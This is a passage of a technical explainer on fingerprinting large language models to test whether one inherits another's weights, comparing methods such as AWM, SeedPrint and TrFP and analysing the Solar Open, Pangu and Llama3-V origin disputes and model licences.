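The test also works on parts of models. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B with each of the 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B and identified which layers Meta had kept when it pruned the larger model. At a cut-off of 0.0001, the 896 comparisons should produce about 0.09 false matches. They also found that Meta had kept units from throughout the first layer instead of simply keeping the first 8,192.

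In one robustness check, the team replaced each feed-forward block of Vicuna 1.5 in turn with a new one, twice as wide, which was randomly initialised and trained to imitate the old block's outputs. The test still showed a match with Llama 2. This makes evasion harder, but it is also a weakness, because a block can match without having inherited any weights. A student model trained on a teacher's hidden states might therefore match too. The first version of the test, which is applied to weights, should be less vulnerable to this.

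Neither version shows which model came first, or whether both came from a third.

### AWM: undoing the reordering before comparing

AWM, Zeng and colleagues' method, combines the two approaches above. It works out how the entries might have been reordered, undoes the reordering, and then compares weights using a score unaffected by any remaining rotation.

1. Find the tokens that both vocabularies contain, and take each model's table of starting numbers for those tokens.
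2. Compute the cosine between every column of one table and every column of the other. Each column is one entry of the hidden state.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of columns with the highest total absolute cosine, and note which pairs have opposite signs.
4. Apply that reordering and those sign flips to the first model's query and key matrices.
5. Compute debiased CKA between the two models' query matrices at each layer, and between their key matrices.
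6. Average the absolute values over all the layers. If the models have different depths, first find the pairing of layers with the highest total similarity.

AWM uses CKA to compare weights, treating the matrix's columns the way REEF treats prompts. A developer can rotate the query and key matrices together in certain ways without changing the model's attention, but CKA ignores rotation, so AWM doesn't have to work out which rotation the developer used. The whole comparison takes under 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card, and 100 shared tokens are enough.

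Unrelated pairs average 0.005 for 7-billion-weight models and 0.003 for 13-billion ones, with a maximum of 0.015. Ordinary descendants of Llama 2 score at least 0.96. Heavily retrained models fall in between. Taking the highest Z-score in the paper as a similarity of 1 gives these approximate scores:

| Descendant | Approximate AWM score |
|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 0.71 |
| CodeGemma 2B | 0.56 |
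| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.04 |

AWM separated all of these from the unrelated pairs, but the last one only narrowly. REEF's threshold of 0.5 would miss at least three of them. A threshold just above 0.015 finds them all, but a single unrelated pair with an unusually high score could exceed it and be mistaken for a related one.

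### SeedPrint: traces of the random starting weights

All the tests so far depend on the models' weights having stayed similar. SeedPrint, Li and colleagues' method, instead checks for biases that a model had before any training.

Even before training, a transformer can predict one token far more often than chance, and which token it is depends on the random seed. Li and colleagues fed 10,000 sequences of random tokens to an untrained 1.2-billion-weight model in the style of GPT-2, and it predicted the same token for 6% of them, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. With a different seed, the most common prediction was a different token, at 10%. This happens because the feed-forward blocks push all inputs towards a common direction, which depends on the random weights, and attention then strengthens the effect by averaging tokens together.

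Training buries these preferences without quite erasing them. SeedPrint tests for what remains:

1. Feed both models the same random sequences, which mean nothing, so that what the models learned matters as little as possible.
2. Average each model's final hidden states and list the entries with the highest averages.
3. Keep the entries that are on both lists.
4. For each of these, compute the rank correlation between the two models' values across the sequences.
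5. Run the same steps on two tables of random numbers, and test whether the models' correlations are higher.

In SeedPrint, a p-value below 0.01 counts as a match. In small models trained on about 10 billion tokens, each trained model matched its own starting weights, with p-values from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003. None matched the starting weights from another seed, even when the training data and its order were the same. SeedPrint also identified the code-trained descendant that REEF and the older weight scores had missed.

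The signal is weaker in large models after long training. The p-value against Llama 2 was 10⁻⁴¹ for the finance model, 0.0005 for Meditron and 0.002 for Code Llama. Code Llama's p-value is only just below the cut-off, and a search through 1,000 unrelated models would turn up about two that low by chance. The starting bias was also much weaker in an untrained Llama-style model, where the most common token came up in fewer than 0.1% of sequences. SeedPrint's main advantage is that it measures a bias that no training data could have produced.

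### TrFP: how much each layer changes the representation

Tang and colleagues' method, TrFP, compares how hidden states change from layer to layer. Two models may arrange prompts similarly at layer 18 but have reached that arrangement through different layer-by-layer changes.

For each prompt, let h₀ be the last token's hidden state before the first layer and hₗ its hidden state after l layers. TrFP computes three numbers at every layer:

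- the size of the layer's change relative to its input, |hₗ₊₁ − hₗ| / |hₗ|
- how much this ratio differs from the previous layer's
- the distance travelled since the start, |hₗ₊₁ − h₀|

Suppose a hidden state with two entries goes from (3, 4) to (6, 8) and then to (6, 0). The first layer changes it by 5, and its input has length 5, so the ratio is 1 and the distance from the start is 5. The second layer changes it by 8 from an input of length 10, so the ratio falls by 0.2 to 0.8, and the distance from the start is again 5. Swapping the two entries or flipping their signs in all three states would leave all these numbers the same.

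The tester then subtracts the average over all prompts at each layer. Without this step, two models could look alike just because both make large changes in their first layers. Next, the tester divides each of the three numbers by its overall spread. The tester then computes the cosine between the two models' sets of three numbers for each prompt and layer, and averages the results. If the models have different depths, the tester compares layers at the same relative depth.

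TrFP scored Code Llama at 0.9993 and Llemma at 0.9995 against Llama 2, and the pruned Sheared-LLaMA models at 0.88 or higher. The stored result for Llama 2 7B takes up 0.07 mebibytes, compared with 384 for ICS, so a registry could hold thousands of them in little space.

### Three newer variations

GhostSpec, FNF and AttnDiff each change one part of these methods. GhostSpec reduces the attention weights to their singular values, the amounts by which a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. These values form a compact record that reordering doesn't affect. FNF finds groups of neurons that activate together and compares how the groups' activity rises and falls over the same inputs. AttnDiff gives a model pairs of prompts with similar wording but conflicting meanings, and measures how its attention shifts between them.

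### How the tests compare

Zeng and colleagues tested five methods on 60 descendants and 90 unrelated pairs. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the number of descendants each method found at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which here means no false alarms, since one in 90 would be 1.1%.

| Method | AUC | Descendants found, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| REEF | 0.778 | 18 |
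| PCS | 0.860 | 26 |
| Spread of attention weights at each layer | 0.957 | 45 |
| HuRef (ICS) | 0.957 | 52 |
| AWM | 1.000 | 60 |

Despite an AUC of 0.778, REEF found fewer than a third of the descendants when no false accusations were allowed. All of HuRef's misses were heavily retrained, pruned or upcycled models. It made no errors on fine-tunes, models trained by reinforcement learning, or models extended to handle images or sound.

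Tang and colleagues used a larger set, with 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, and a fixed threshold of 0.5.

| Method | Related pairs found | False alarms | Average, related | Average, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | 77 of 84 | 0 of 588 | 0.906 | 0.034 |
| ICS | 92 of 98 | 0 of 672 | 0.933 | 0.003 |
| REEF | 98 of 98 | 672 of 672 | 0.889 | 0.728 |
| AttnDiff | 98 of 98 | 480 of 672 | 0.988 | 0.751 |
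| TrFP | 98 of 98 | 0 of 672 | 0.887 | 0.248 |

PCS can't read the quantised models, so its row leaves them out. REEF accepted every pair, related or not.

The fixed threshold of 0.5 favours TrFP, whose average scores for related and unrelated pairs fall on either side of it. Both of AttnDiff's averages are well above 0.5, and a threshold of 0.9 might have separated most of its related pairs from its unrelated ones. ICS would probably do better with a lower threshold, since its unrelated pairs average 0.003. At least one of ICS's misses looks like a calculation error, because it scored OLMo-2 7B and a quantised copy at 0.007, although rounding the weights should hardly change them.

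In both studies, the researchers who proposed the winning method also chose the models and settings. Boyi Zeng is the first author of both AWM and HuRef, the earlier method that is the weight-based runner-up in the first table. Neither study compares AWM with TrFP. Tang's 672 unrelated pairs come from only seven model families, three of them Alibaba's, so the absence of false alarms from TrFP supports a much weaker bound on its false-alarm rate than the rule of three gives for 672 independent comparisons. Neither table includes Zhu and colleagues' tests, although they are the only ones here with a proven false-alarm rate.

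### Deliberate disguise

Tang and colleagues disguised Qwen2.5-7b and Llama-3.1-8b by relabelling their internal entries in several ways. Scores from ICS, REEF, AttnDiff and TrFP stayed above 0.99, but PCS fell to 0.09 and 0.04 when the relabellings were combined. Zeng and colleagues tested AWM against relabelling, sign flips, scaling and rotation, and it identified every disguised model. SeedPrint compares entries with the same number in both models, so relabelling should defeat it when it is run on hidden states. A tester could instead run it on the scores for each output token, because the vocabulary fixes their order.

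Zhang and colleagues reported the opposite for ICS, which fell to 0.19 after they reordered Llama 2. Their experiment was probably faulty. A consistent reordering leaves a model's outputs unchanged, but the output similarity they measured fell to zero for all three models they reordered, so they seem to have changed what the models compute.

No test works against every attempt to hide a model's origin. Zhu and colleagues describe other changes that defeat HuRef without changing a model's answers, and they accept that nobody can list all such changes. Running several tests that rely on different parts of the model makes evasion harder, since a change that hides one trace may leave another.

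Keeping the test prompts private helps protect methods that use hidden states against evasion. Tang and colleagues simulated a developer who knows how TrFP works and trains a model to score low on it. The score fell almost to −1 on the prompts used in that training, but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's own prompts, which the simulated developer never saw. Training harder against the score mainly made the model worse. A tester should therefore publish the method but keep the prompts secret until the test is over. The tester could also give a copy of the prompts to a third party beforehand, to show that nobody chose them afterwards.

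### When only the outputs are available

Many commercial models run only on their developer's servers, but some services return a score for every token in the vocabulary. A model's last step turns a hidden state of perhaps 4,096 entries into scores for 32,000 or more tokens, so the possible sets of scores lie in a small subspace determined by the output layer's weights. Zhang and colleagues compared these subspaces and found similarities to Llama 2 of 0.78 for Code Llama and 0.64 for Llemma, whereas FuseLLM's two teachers scored almost 0. Changes to the vocabulary weaken the test. Chinese-Llama-2, which has an enlarged vocabulary, scored lower than Code Llama, at 0.70, despite far less training.

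If the service returns only text, the tester can count how often two models begin their answers with the same token:

1. Choose prompts with many plausible continuations, since every competent model agrees on easy ones.
2. Set both models to give their most likely answer, and record the first token.
3. Do the same with several comparison models that resemble the suspect.
4. Test whether the suspect agrees with the base more often than every comparison model does.

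Suppose the suspect model agrees with the base on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and the best of ten comparison models agrees on 560. The difference is 6 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.2, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about 0.3% of the time. Allowing for the ten comparisons raises this to about 3%.

Even a clear result supports only a modest conclusion, because distillation and shared data also make models' answers alike. Zhu and colleagues found that the predictions of Code Llama, a descendant of Llama 2, diverged more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models, the first Llama and Amber. The service can also add hidden instructions that change the answers. Zeng and colleagues warn that such instructions, and ordinary instruction tuning, often make output-based methods fail.

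Outputs carry traces of individual models. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, could tell apart text from models trained on identical data, even when the models differed only in their random seeds. These traces help identify which of several known models wrote a text. But further training changes how a model writes, so a descendant may not keep its parent's style. Output tests are therefore most useful for deciding whether to ask a developer for access to the weights.

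### Choosing a test

A tester with both sets of weights could start with AWM and the two independence tests, which are quick and check directly for inheritance. A high REEF score with an AWM score near zero suggests that the models merely learned similar things, although extreme pruning can also push AWM close to zero. A low PCS with a high AWM score suggests relabelled entries or a mistake in aligning the matrices.

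| Test | Access needed | What it survives | What misleads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights of both models, with matching shapes | Fine-tuning; partly, continued pretraining | Relabelling, pruning, an enlarged vocabulary, normalisation weights |
| ICS | Weights of both models | Relabelling, fine-tuning, added pictures or sound | Heavy retraining, the choice of tokens |
| Independence test on weights | Weights of both models, same architecture | At least 700 billion tokens of further training; shared data | Relabelling, which hides a match |
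| Independence test by double pairing | Weights of both models | Relabelling, pruning, retrained blocks | Possibly training on another model's hidden states |
| AWM | Weights of both models and some shared tokens | Relabelling, rotation, upcycling, 5.5 trillion tokens of further training | Extreme pruning, which leaves little margin; a threshold set too high |
| SeedPrint | Hidden states or token scores on random inputs | Different training data; 500 billion tokens of further training, narrowly | Relabelling, if it uses hidden states; searches through many models |
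| TrFP | Hidden states at every layer | Relabelling, pruning, quantisation, merging | Training against known prompts; untested families of models |
| Comparing token scores | Scores for the whole vocabulary | Relabelling and pruning | Changes to the vocabulary |
| Comparing answers | Text only | Relabelling | Distillation, shared data, hidden instructions, instruction tuning |

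## Public disputes over origin, and how to word a finding

On 1 January 2026 Seok-hyun Ko, who runs the South Korean startup Sionic AI, accused another startup, Upstage, of entering a copied Chinese model in the government's national model competition. He said Upstage had fine-tuned its entry, Solar Open 100B, from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage's model card, *Solar Open*, describes the model as trained "entirely from scratch". Ko apologised the next day, after critics pointed out that the statistic he had relied on is high for almost any two language models.

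Ko had compared normalisation weights. A layer rescales its input, then multiplies each entry by one of these learned numbers. He computed the cosine between the lists of 4,096 normalisation weights at a given point in each model. KoreaTechDesk reports his score as 96.8%, while his company's later re-analysis gives it as 0.99. The score varies between layers, so the two figures may come from different layers.

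### Why the cosine was so high

Developers usually set normalisation weights to 1 at the start of training, and nearly all of these weights stay positive. Two lists of positive numbers with little variation point in nearly the same direction, whatever pattern each contains.

The lists (0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1) and (0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1) have a cosine of 0.99 but a Pearson correlation of 0. Multiplying their matching entries and adding the results gives 4.00. Doing the same for each list with itself gives 4.04, so the cosine is 4.00/4.04, or 0.99. The Pearson correlation is the cosine after subtracting each list's mean from its entries. Both means are 1, so the lists become (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and the products of their matching entries add up to 0.

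In general, let c₁ and c₂ be the standard deviation of each list divided by its mean, and let r be the correlation. Then

cosine = (1 + r c₁c₂) / √((1 + c₁²)(1 + c₂²))

| Standard deviation of both lists, relative to the mean | Cosine with no correlation | Cosine with perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.96 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.92 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 1 |

Two uncorrelated lists would reach Ko's cosine of 0.968 if each varied by about 18% around its mean. A tester can catch this error without the formula by shuffling one list and recomputing the cosine. Shuffling destroys any match between entries but keeps the mean and spread the same, so if the cosine stays high, the original score did not depend on a match.

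### The accuser's own re-analysis

Ko's company, Sionic AI, published a correction, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, in its GitHub repository sionic-ai/solar-vs-glm. The correction subtracts the means and adds two controls that the accusation lacked. One is INTELLECT-3, an acknowledged fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and the other is Phi-3.5-MoE, an unrelated Microsoft model with the same width.

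| Pair | Relation | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | Base and descendant | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Solar Open | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Solar Open and Phi | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Solar was at least as similar to Phi as to GLM by Ko's original measure, so he would have had no basis for his accusation if he had run the Phi comparison first.

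The correlations also show no sign that Solar's layers correspond to GLM's. They averaged 0.0130 between layers with the same number and 0.0108 between layers with different numbers. With 4,096 entries, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.016, positive or negative.

The sizes of the normalisation weights are further evidence against Solar having been fine-tuned from GLM. The weights before attention average about 1.0 in GLM and 0.3 to 0.4 in Solar. When Prime Intellect fine-tuned GLM into INTELLECT-3, these weights moved by about 0.0005 on average in the first layer and by about a millionth in layer 40. To turn GLM into Solar, fine-tuning would have had to move them over a thousand times as far.

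The re-analysis doesn't rule out every kind of descent. Its one known descendant had only light further training, so a heavily retrained model might have a much lower correlation. Reordering the hidden state's entries would also reduce the correlation to about zero. A developer could also set all the normalisation weights to 1 and multiply the old values into the matrices that follow, without changing the model's answers. Sionic AI itself concludes that normalisation weights are too small a part of a model to decide the question, and recommends HuRef and REEF instead. AWM would be a better choice than REEF, which flagged every unrelated pair in Tang and colleagues' test.

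The repository's detailed figures are inconsistent, so anyone citing them should first rerun the published scripts. The repository lists a cosine of 0.99 between Solar and GLM at layer 27, but its table gives an average of 0.9497 over 47 layers, with a standard deviation of 0.0012. A single layer at 0.99 would raise the standard deviation to at least 0.006.

### Upstage's reply

Upstage held a public session on 2 January and streamed it online. According to Digital Today, chief executive Sung Hoon Kim showed training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. KoreaTechDesk reported that the loss curves began high and fell gradually, while scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose.

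Kim also said that the disputed weights were only 0.0004% of the model. That figure is right, since the model has 48 layers with two lists of 4,096 normalisation weights each, or about 393,000 weights out of 102.6 billion. But he added that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models, which doesn't follow, because Ko hadn't compared the rest. KoreaTechDesk misreported the 0.0004% as the share of Solar's parameters that matched GLM's.

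Kim's argument about tokenisers was also weaker than it sounded. Solar's vocabulary has about 196,000 entries, GLM's has about 150,000, and they share about 80,000. Kim gave the overlap as 41%, compared with the 70% or more that he said is typical of tokenisers from one family. But 41% is the share of Solar's vocabulary, and the same entries make up 53% of GLM's. A developer can also give an inherited model a new tokeniser, so a different vocabulary doesn't show that the weights are new. The overlap is far larger than AWM needs, so a tester could run it on these two models.

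After deleting his report, Ko instead said that Upstage appeared to have used most of GLM's training code without crediting it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. Kim answered that Upstage couldn't have copied the training code because major developers don't publish theirs.

However, the code for running a finished model is public, and Solar's does resemble GLM's. In Hugging Face's transformers library, Solar's mixture-of-experts block, normalisation step and two of its main model classes are GLM's under new names, while its attention comes from Llama. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) names GLM-4.5 among four reference designs and says that Upstage stayed close to it and to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in how the model uses its experts. For each token, Solar uses eight of its 128 experts, plus one that is always active. Unlike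 GLM, it has no ordinary dense layers at the start. Upstage acknowledged using open-source code for running the model and corrected its licence notice. All this is evidence of a borrowed design, but not of who trained the weights.

Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* reprints Ko's apology for publishing without rigorous checks. In it, he concedes that the cosine similarity between layer values can't establish whether two models share weights.

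### What the ministry required and decided

South Korea's science ministry also had to decide whether Solar met its requirement for newly initialised weights. KoreaTechDesk reports that the ministry wanted a complete record of training as well. The Korea Times reported that ten outside experts read the teams' technical reports and training logs.

Upstage passed on 15 January. In the briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said every team except Naver Cloud had designed its own model and trained its own weights. Experts had criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom credited their sources, but treated this as an ethical shortcoming that didn't affect whether the two companies passed.

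No one needed a similarity score to show that Naver had borrowed encoder weights, because Naver disclosed it in its own technical report. Naver later explained that it had encoders of its own and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the model. The ministry didn't consider this explanation because it arrived after the evaluation had begun, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). The ministry promised more detailed rules, with scores that depend on how much of the training a team does itself.

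The second evaluation again checked minimum standards of independence (Money Today, *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models*, 2026). Upstage advanced again in August, this time with Solar Open2 (Lee, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, 2026).

The panel's decision is better evidence that Solar is independent than the low correlation is, because the panel's members could inspect the training records. But the ministry's briefing gave their conclusion without their calculations, so outsiders have to trust their judgement.

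### Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

Six months earlier, Huawei had faced a similar accusation based on a better statistic. Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture of experts with 72 billion weights, at the end of June 2025. Within days a group calling itself HonestAGI said that Huawei had made it by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling normally multiplies only the feed-forward blocks and keeps the attention weights, so the group compared those. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) describes the method:

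1. In every layer, compute the standard deviation of the numbers in the query matrix. Do the same for the key, value and output matrices.
2. Treat each set of standard deviations as a curve that runs from the first layer to the last, and rescale it to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Correlate one model's curves with the other's.

Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.927. As controls, the group used known descendants, whose curves had stayed close to their base's after further training, and models from other families, whose curves differed more. It also noted that both Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B add a bias, an extra learned constant, when they compute queries, keys and values. Most current models don't do this, but Huawei could have copied this design choice without copying any weights.

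Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model. It said it had trained Pangu on its own Ascend chips, and that some of the code followed open-source practice and carried the required notices. Pangu's developers also ran the accusers' calculation on other models and reported 0.87 between Baichuan2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B, and 0.86 between Baichuan2-13B and Qwen2.5-14B, although Baichuan and Alibaba are different companies.

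This method avoids Ko's error by subtracting the mean, but it can still lead to a related one. Standard deviations may change with depth similarly in many models, because developers use similar designs and training recipes. Suppose that each model's curve is a common trend plus variation of its own, and that the two models' own variations are uncorrelated. The correlation between the curves then equals the trend's share of the variance, so two unrelated models score 0.86 if the trend makes up 86% of the variance in both. A p-value that treats the 48 layers as independent observations would make this look like overwhelming evidence, although most of the agreement comes from one smooth trend. The remedy is to average the curves of many unrelated models, subtract that average from the curves of the two models being compared, and correlate what remains.

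In Zeng and colleagues' comparison of five methods, this statistic identified three-quarters of the descendants with no false positives, so it is some evidence of descent. But it did worse than HuRef and AWM, and AWM also identified all ten upcycled models. The 0.927 result is therefore a good reason to run a stronger test on Pangu, but too weak to establish that Huawei derived it from the other company's model. Both companies published their weights, and the two models have the same width and number of layers, so a tester can compare the attention matrices directly instead of only their standard deviations.

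A few days later, an anonymous letter, purportedly from a member of the Pangu team, alleged that Huawei had reused other companies' models more widely. Someone who worked on the model could know where its weights came from, so their testimony could be stronger evidence than any correlation. But readers could not verify who wrote the letter.

### Cases in which the developers admitted it

In the Llama3-V dispute, the evidence of origin was conclusive. Three students in the United States released Llama3-V in May 2024 as a cheap model for reading images. Users soon noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which Tsinghua University researchers and the Chinese company ModelBest had released shortly before. Llama3-V's weights ran in MiniCPM's code once someone had renamed the variables, and they looked like MiniCPM's weights with random noise added.

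The most striking evidence was that Llama3-V could read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo strips more than two thousand years old, and made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. MiniCPM's developers had trained it to read them using images they had scanned and labelled themselves and had not published, so shared training data couldn't explain the match. Distillation might have explained it, but it wouldn't have produced nearly identical weights. Two of the three students apologised in early June and withdrew Llama3-V.

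In March 2026 the American company Cursor launched a programming model, Composer 2, without naming its base. A user found the name of Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, in an identifier returned by Cursor's service. Cursor's staff then confirmed that they had started from Kimi. They said that about a quarter of the total computation had gone into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training, and that not naming the base had been a mistake. Outsiders couldn't have established the model's origin by comparing its representations with Kimi's, because Composer's weights are closed.

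Developers also openly say which model they started from. The European Open Source AI Index lists Mistral-7B as the base of SOLAR-10.7B, which Upstage released in 2023. A company that has built openly on another model can still train its next one from random weights, so an accuser can't use SOLAR's origin to show that a later Upstage model was also derived from another.

### Why no similarity score proves training from scratch

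A similarity test compares a suspect only with the models the tester chose. If Solar doesn't match GLM-4.5-Air, it may still match one of the millions of models that nobody tried, or one that its owner never published. A descendant can also score low against its base if its developer disguised the weights or retrained them heavily. A tester who finds no match can therefore report only that the tests used found none among the models compared.

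An auditor with access to the training records can use them to support the positive claim, because they cover the suspect model's own history and don't require the auditor to guess the right parent.

1. **Regenerate the starting weights.** If the developer kept the random seed and the initialisation code, the auditor can run the code and compare the result with the first checkpoint. No seed would reproduce another developer's trained weights.
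2. **Check the first recorded loss.** A model with random weights gives every token roughly the same probability, so its loss starts near the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. For Solar's 196,608 tokens that is 12.2. A model that inherited its weights and its tokeniser would start at perhaps 2 or 3. One with inherited layers and a new vocabulary might also start near 12, but would improve much faster.
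3. **Follow the checkpoints.** Each one should be a close relative of the one before it. If the developer swapped in another model halfway through, the weights would jump.
4. **Repeat part of the training.** The auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two should agree apart from small differences in rounding.
5. **Match the last checkpoint to the released model.** Otherwise, a developer could show genuine records for one model and publish another.

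The auditor can also check whether the developer had enough computing power for the claimed training run. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use. Solar uses 12 billion weights for each token and was trained on about 20 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The *Solar Open Technical Report* gives a target of three months on 480 Nvidia B200 chips. To finish in that time, each chip would have to average about 390 trillion operations a second, roughly a sixth of its peak speed, so the claimed run is feasible. A required speed above the chips' peak would have ruled it out.

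Charts shown at a press event are much weaker evidence than files an auditor can run, because the developer chooses which charts to show and could make them after the fact. Logs are harder to forge if an outside company stored and dated them during training. Weights & Biases presents Solar as a case where such logs proved a model's origin in *How Upstage proved the origin of their leading AI model*, but the company sells software for recording training runs and so has a commercial interest in the story.

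Even complete records of the weights don't rule out distillation, so an auditor judging full independence would also need the training data.

### A ladder of findings

The word "copied" can mean anything from a borrowed design to stolen weights, so a report on a model's origin should state the strongest specific finding that its evidence supports. The findings below are ordered from weakest to strongest.

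| Finding | Evidence it needs | What would rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| The models have similar representations | Debiased CKA well above its shuffled level, with the prompts, token and layers stated | An error in the code, or a few outlying prompts that account for the score |
| The models are unusually similar | A score above those of nearly all comparable unrelated models | Independently trained models that score as high, especially ones trained on the same data |
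| The similarity is consistent with descent | An unusually high score that also lies in the range of acknowledged descendants | A reliable weight test that finds no connection, or verified records of training from random weights |
| The models have a common origin | A weight test that shared data can't explain, such as AWM or an independence test, repeated by someone else | Misaligned weights, a comparison model that also matches, or training on the other model's hidden states |
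| The suspect inherited weights from the named model | Evidence of a common origin, plus evidence of direction, such as dated checkpoints, traces of private data or an admission | A checkpoint of the suspect that predates the named model, or a third model from which both descend |

Readers tend to take "consistent with descent" to mean "probably descended", but a result can be consistent with both descent and independent origin. A tester who uses the phrase should therefore state how many comparable unrelated models scored at least as high.

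For Pangu, the published statistic supports wording like this: "The spread of attention weights varies across layers in Pangu Pro MoE much as it does in Qwen2.5-14B. This is consistent with descent, but slightly weaker similarity has also been reported between models from different companies." The Llama3-V evidence supports the strongest finding in the table.

The Solar case calls for a negative finding: "The normalisation weights of Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air are no more correlated than those of unrelated models. This is strong evidence against ordinary fine-tuning from GLM-4.5-Air, but the test would miss a descendant whose weights had been reordered." This finding would not justify writing that Upstage trained its model from scratch, because that conclusion requires the training records.

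The hardest part of the strongest finding is showing which model came from the other. Release dates help, but a company may finish a model months before publishing it. Intermediate checkpoints of the base are more useful. If the suspect model matches the base's final weights more closely than it matches any earlier checkpoint, it probably branched off at the end of the base's training. That pattern would be hard to explain if the base had come from the suspect.

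Before publishing an accusation, a tester should also send the developer the results and ask for records. In Ko's case that would probably have taken a day.

### What descent means under a licence

A developer can build on another company's model without breaking its licence. Zhipu released GLM-4.5-Air under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and sell it as long as they keep the copyright notice. If Upstage had built Solar on GLM and kept the notice, it would have complied with the licence but still broken the competition's rules and made a false statement on its model card. Alibaba published Qwen2.5-14B under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so the serious charge against Huawei was that it had misdescribed its model, along with any failure to keep Alibaba's notices.

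Some licences ask for more, and 서 found large differences even among the four Korean teams in the second evaluation.

| Licence | Example | Main duties for someone who releases a descendant |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | GLM-4.5-Air | Keep the copyright and licence notice |
| Apache 2.0 | Qwen2.5-14B, SK Telecom's A.X K2, LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 | Include the licence, keep existing notices and mark changed files |
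| Modified MIT | Kimi K2.5 | Keep the notice, and display Kimi's name in products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Upstage Solar License | Solar Open 2 | Put "Solar" at the front of the model's name and display "Built with Solar" |
| Motif's licence | Motif 3 beta | Get written permission for any commercial use |

To show that a derived model breaches a licence, a tester has to identify the exact release it came from, since companies change licences between versions. LG, for example, used its own terms for its first model in the competition and Apache 2.0 for the second. The tester then has to check whether the derived model's developer met the licence's conditions or had a separate agreement. In the case of Composer 2, Cursor's reported revenue was far above the level at which Kimi's licence requires attribution, but Moonshot said that Cursor was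 using Kimi through an authorised commercial arrangement with a hosting company.

A test that shows only that two models have a common origin may not identify whose licence applies. Both models could be lawfully derived from a third, in which case neither developer would have obligations to the other. In most countries, courts have also not yet settled whether copyright protects model weights, so a claim for breach of a licence might not succeed.

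Licences also matter to the argument over national models. In Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, argues that the ministry should reconsider its focus on training from scratch, because what counts is the right to modify and run a model independently. A descendant of a model released under MIT or Apache 2.0 would generally meet that standard, but it would still fail the ministry's, which also requires a team to have learned to train a model itself.
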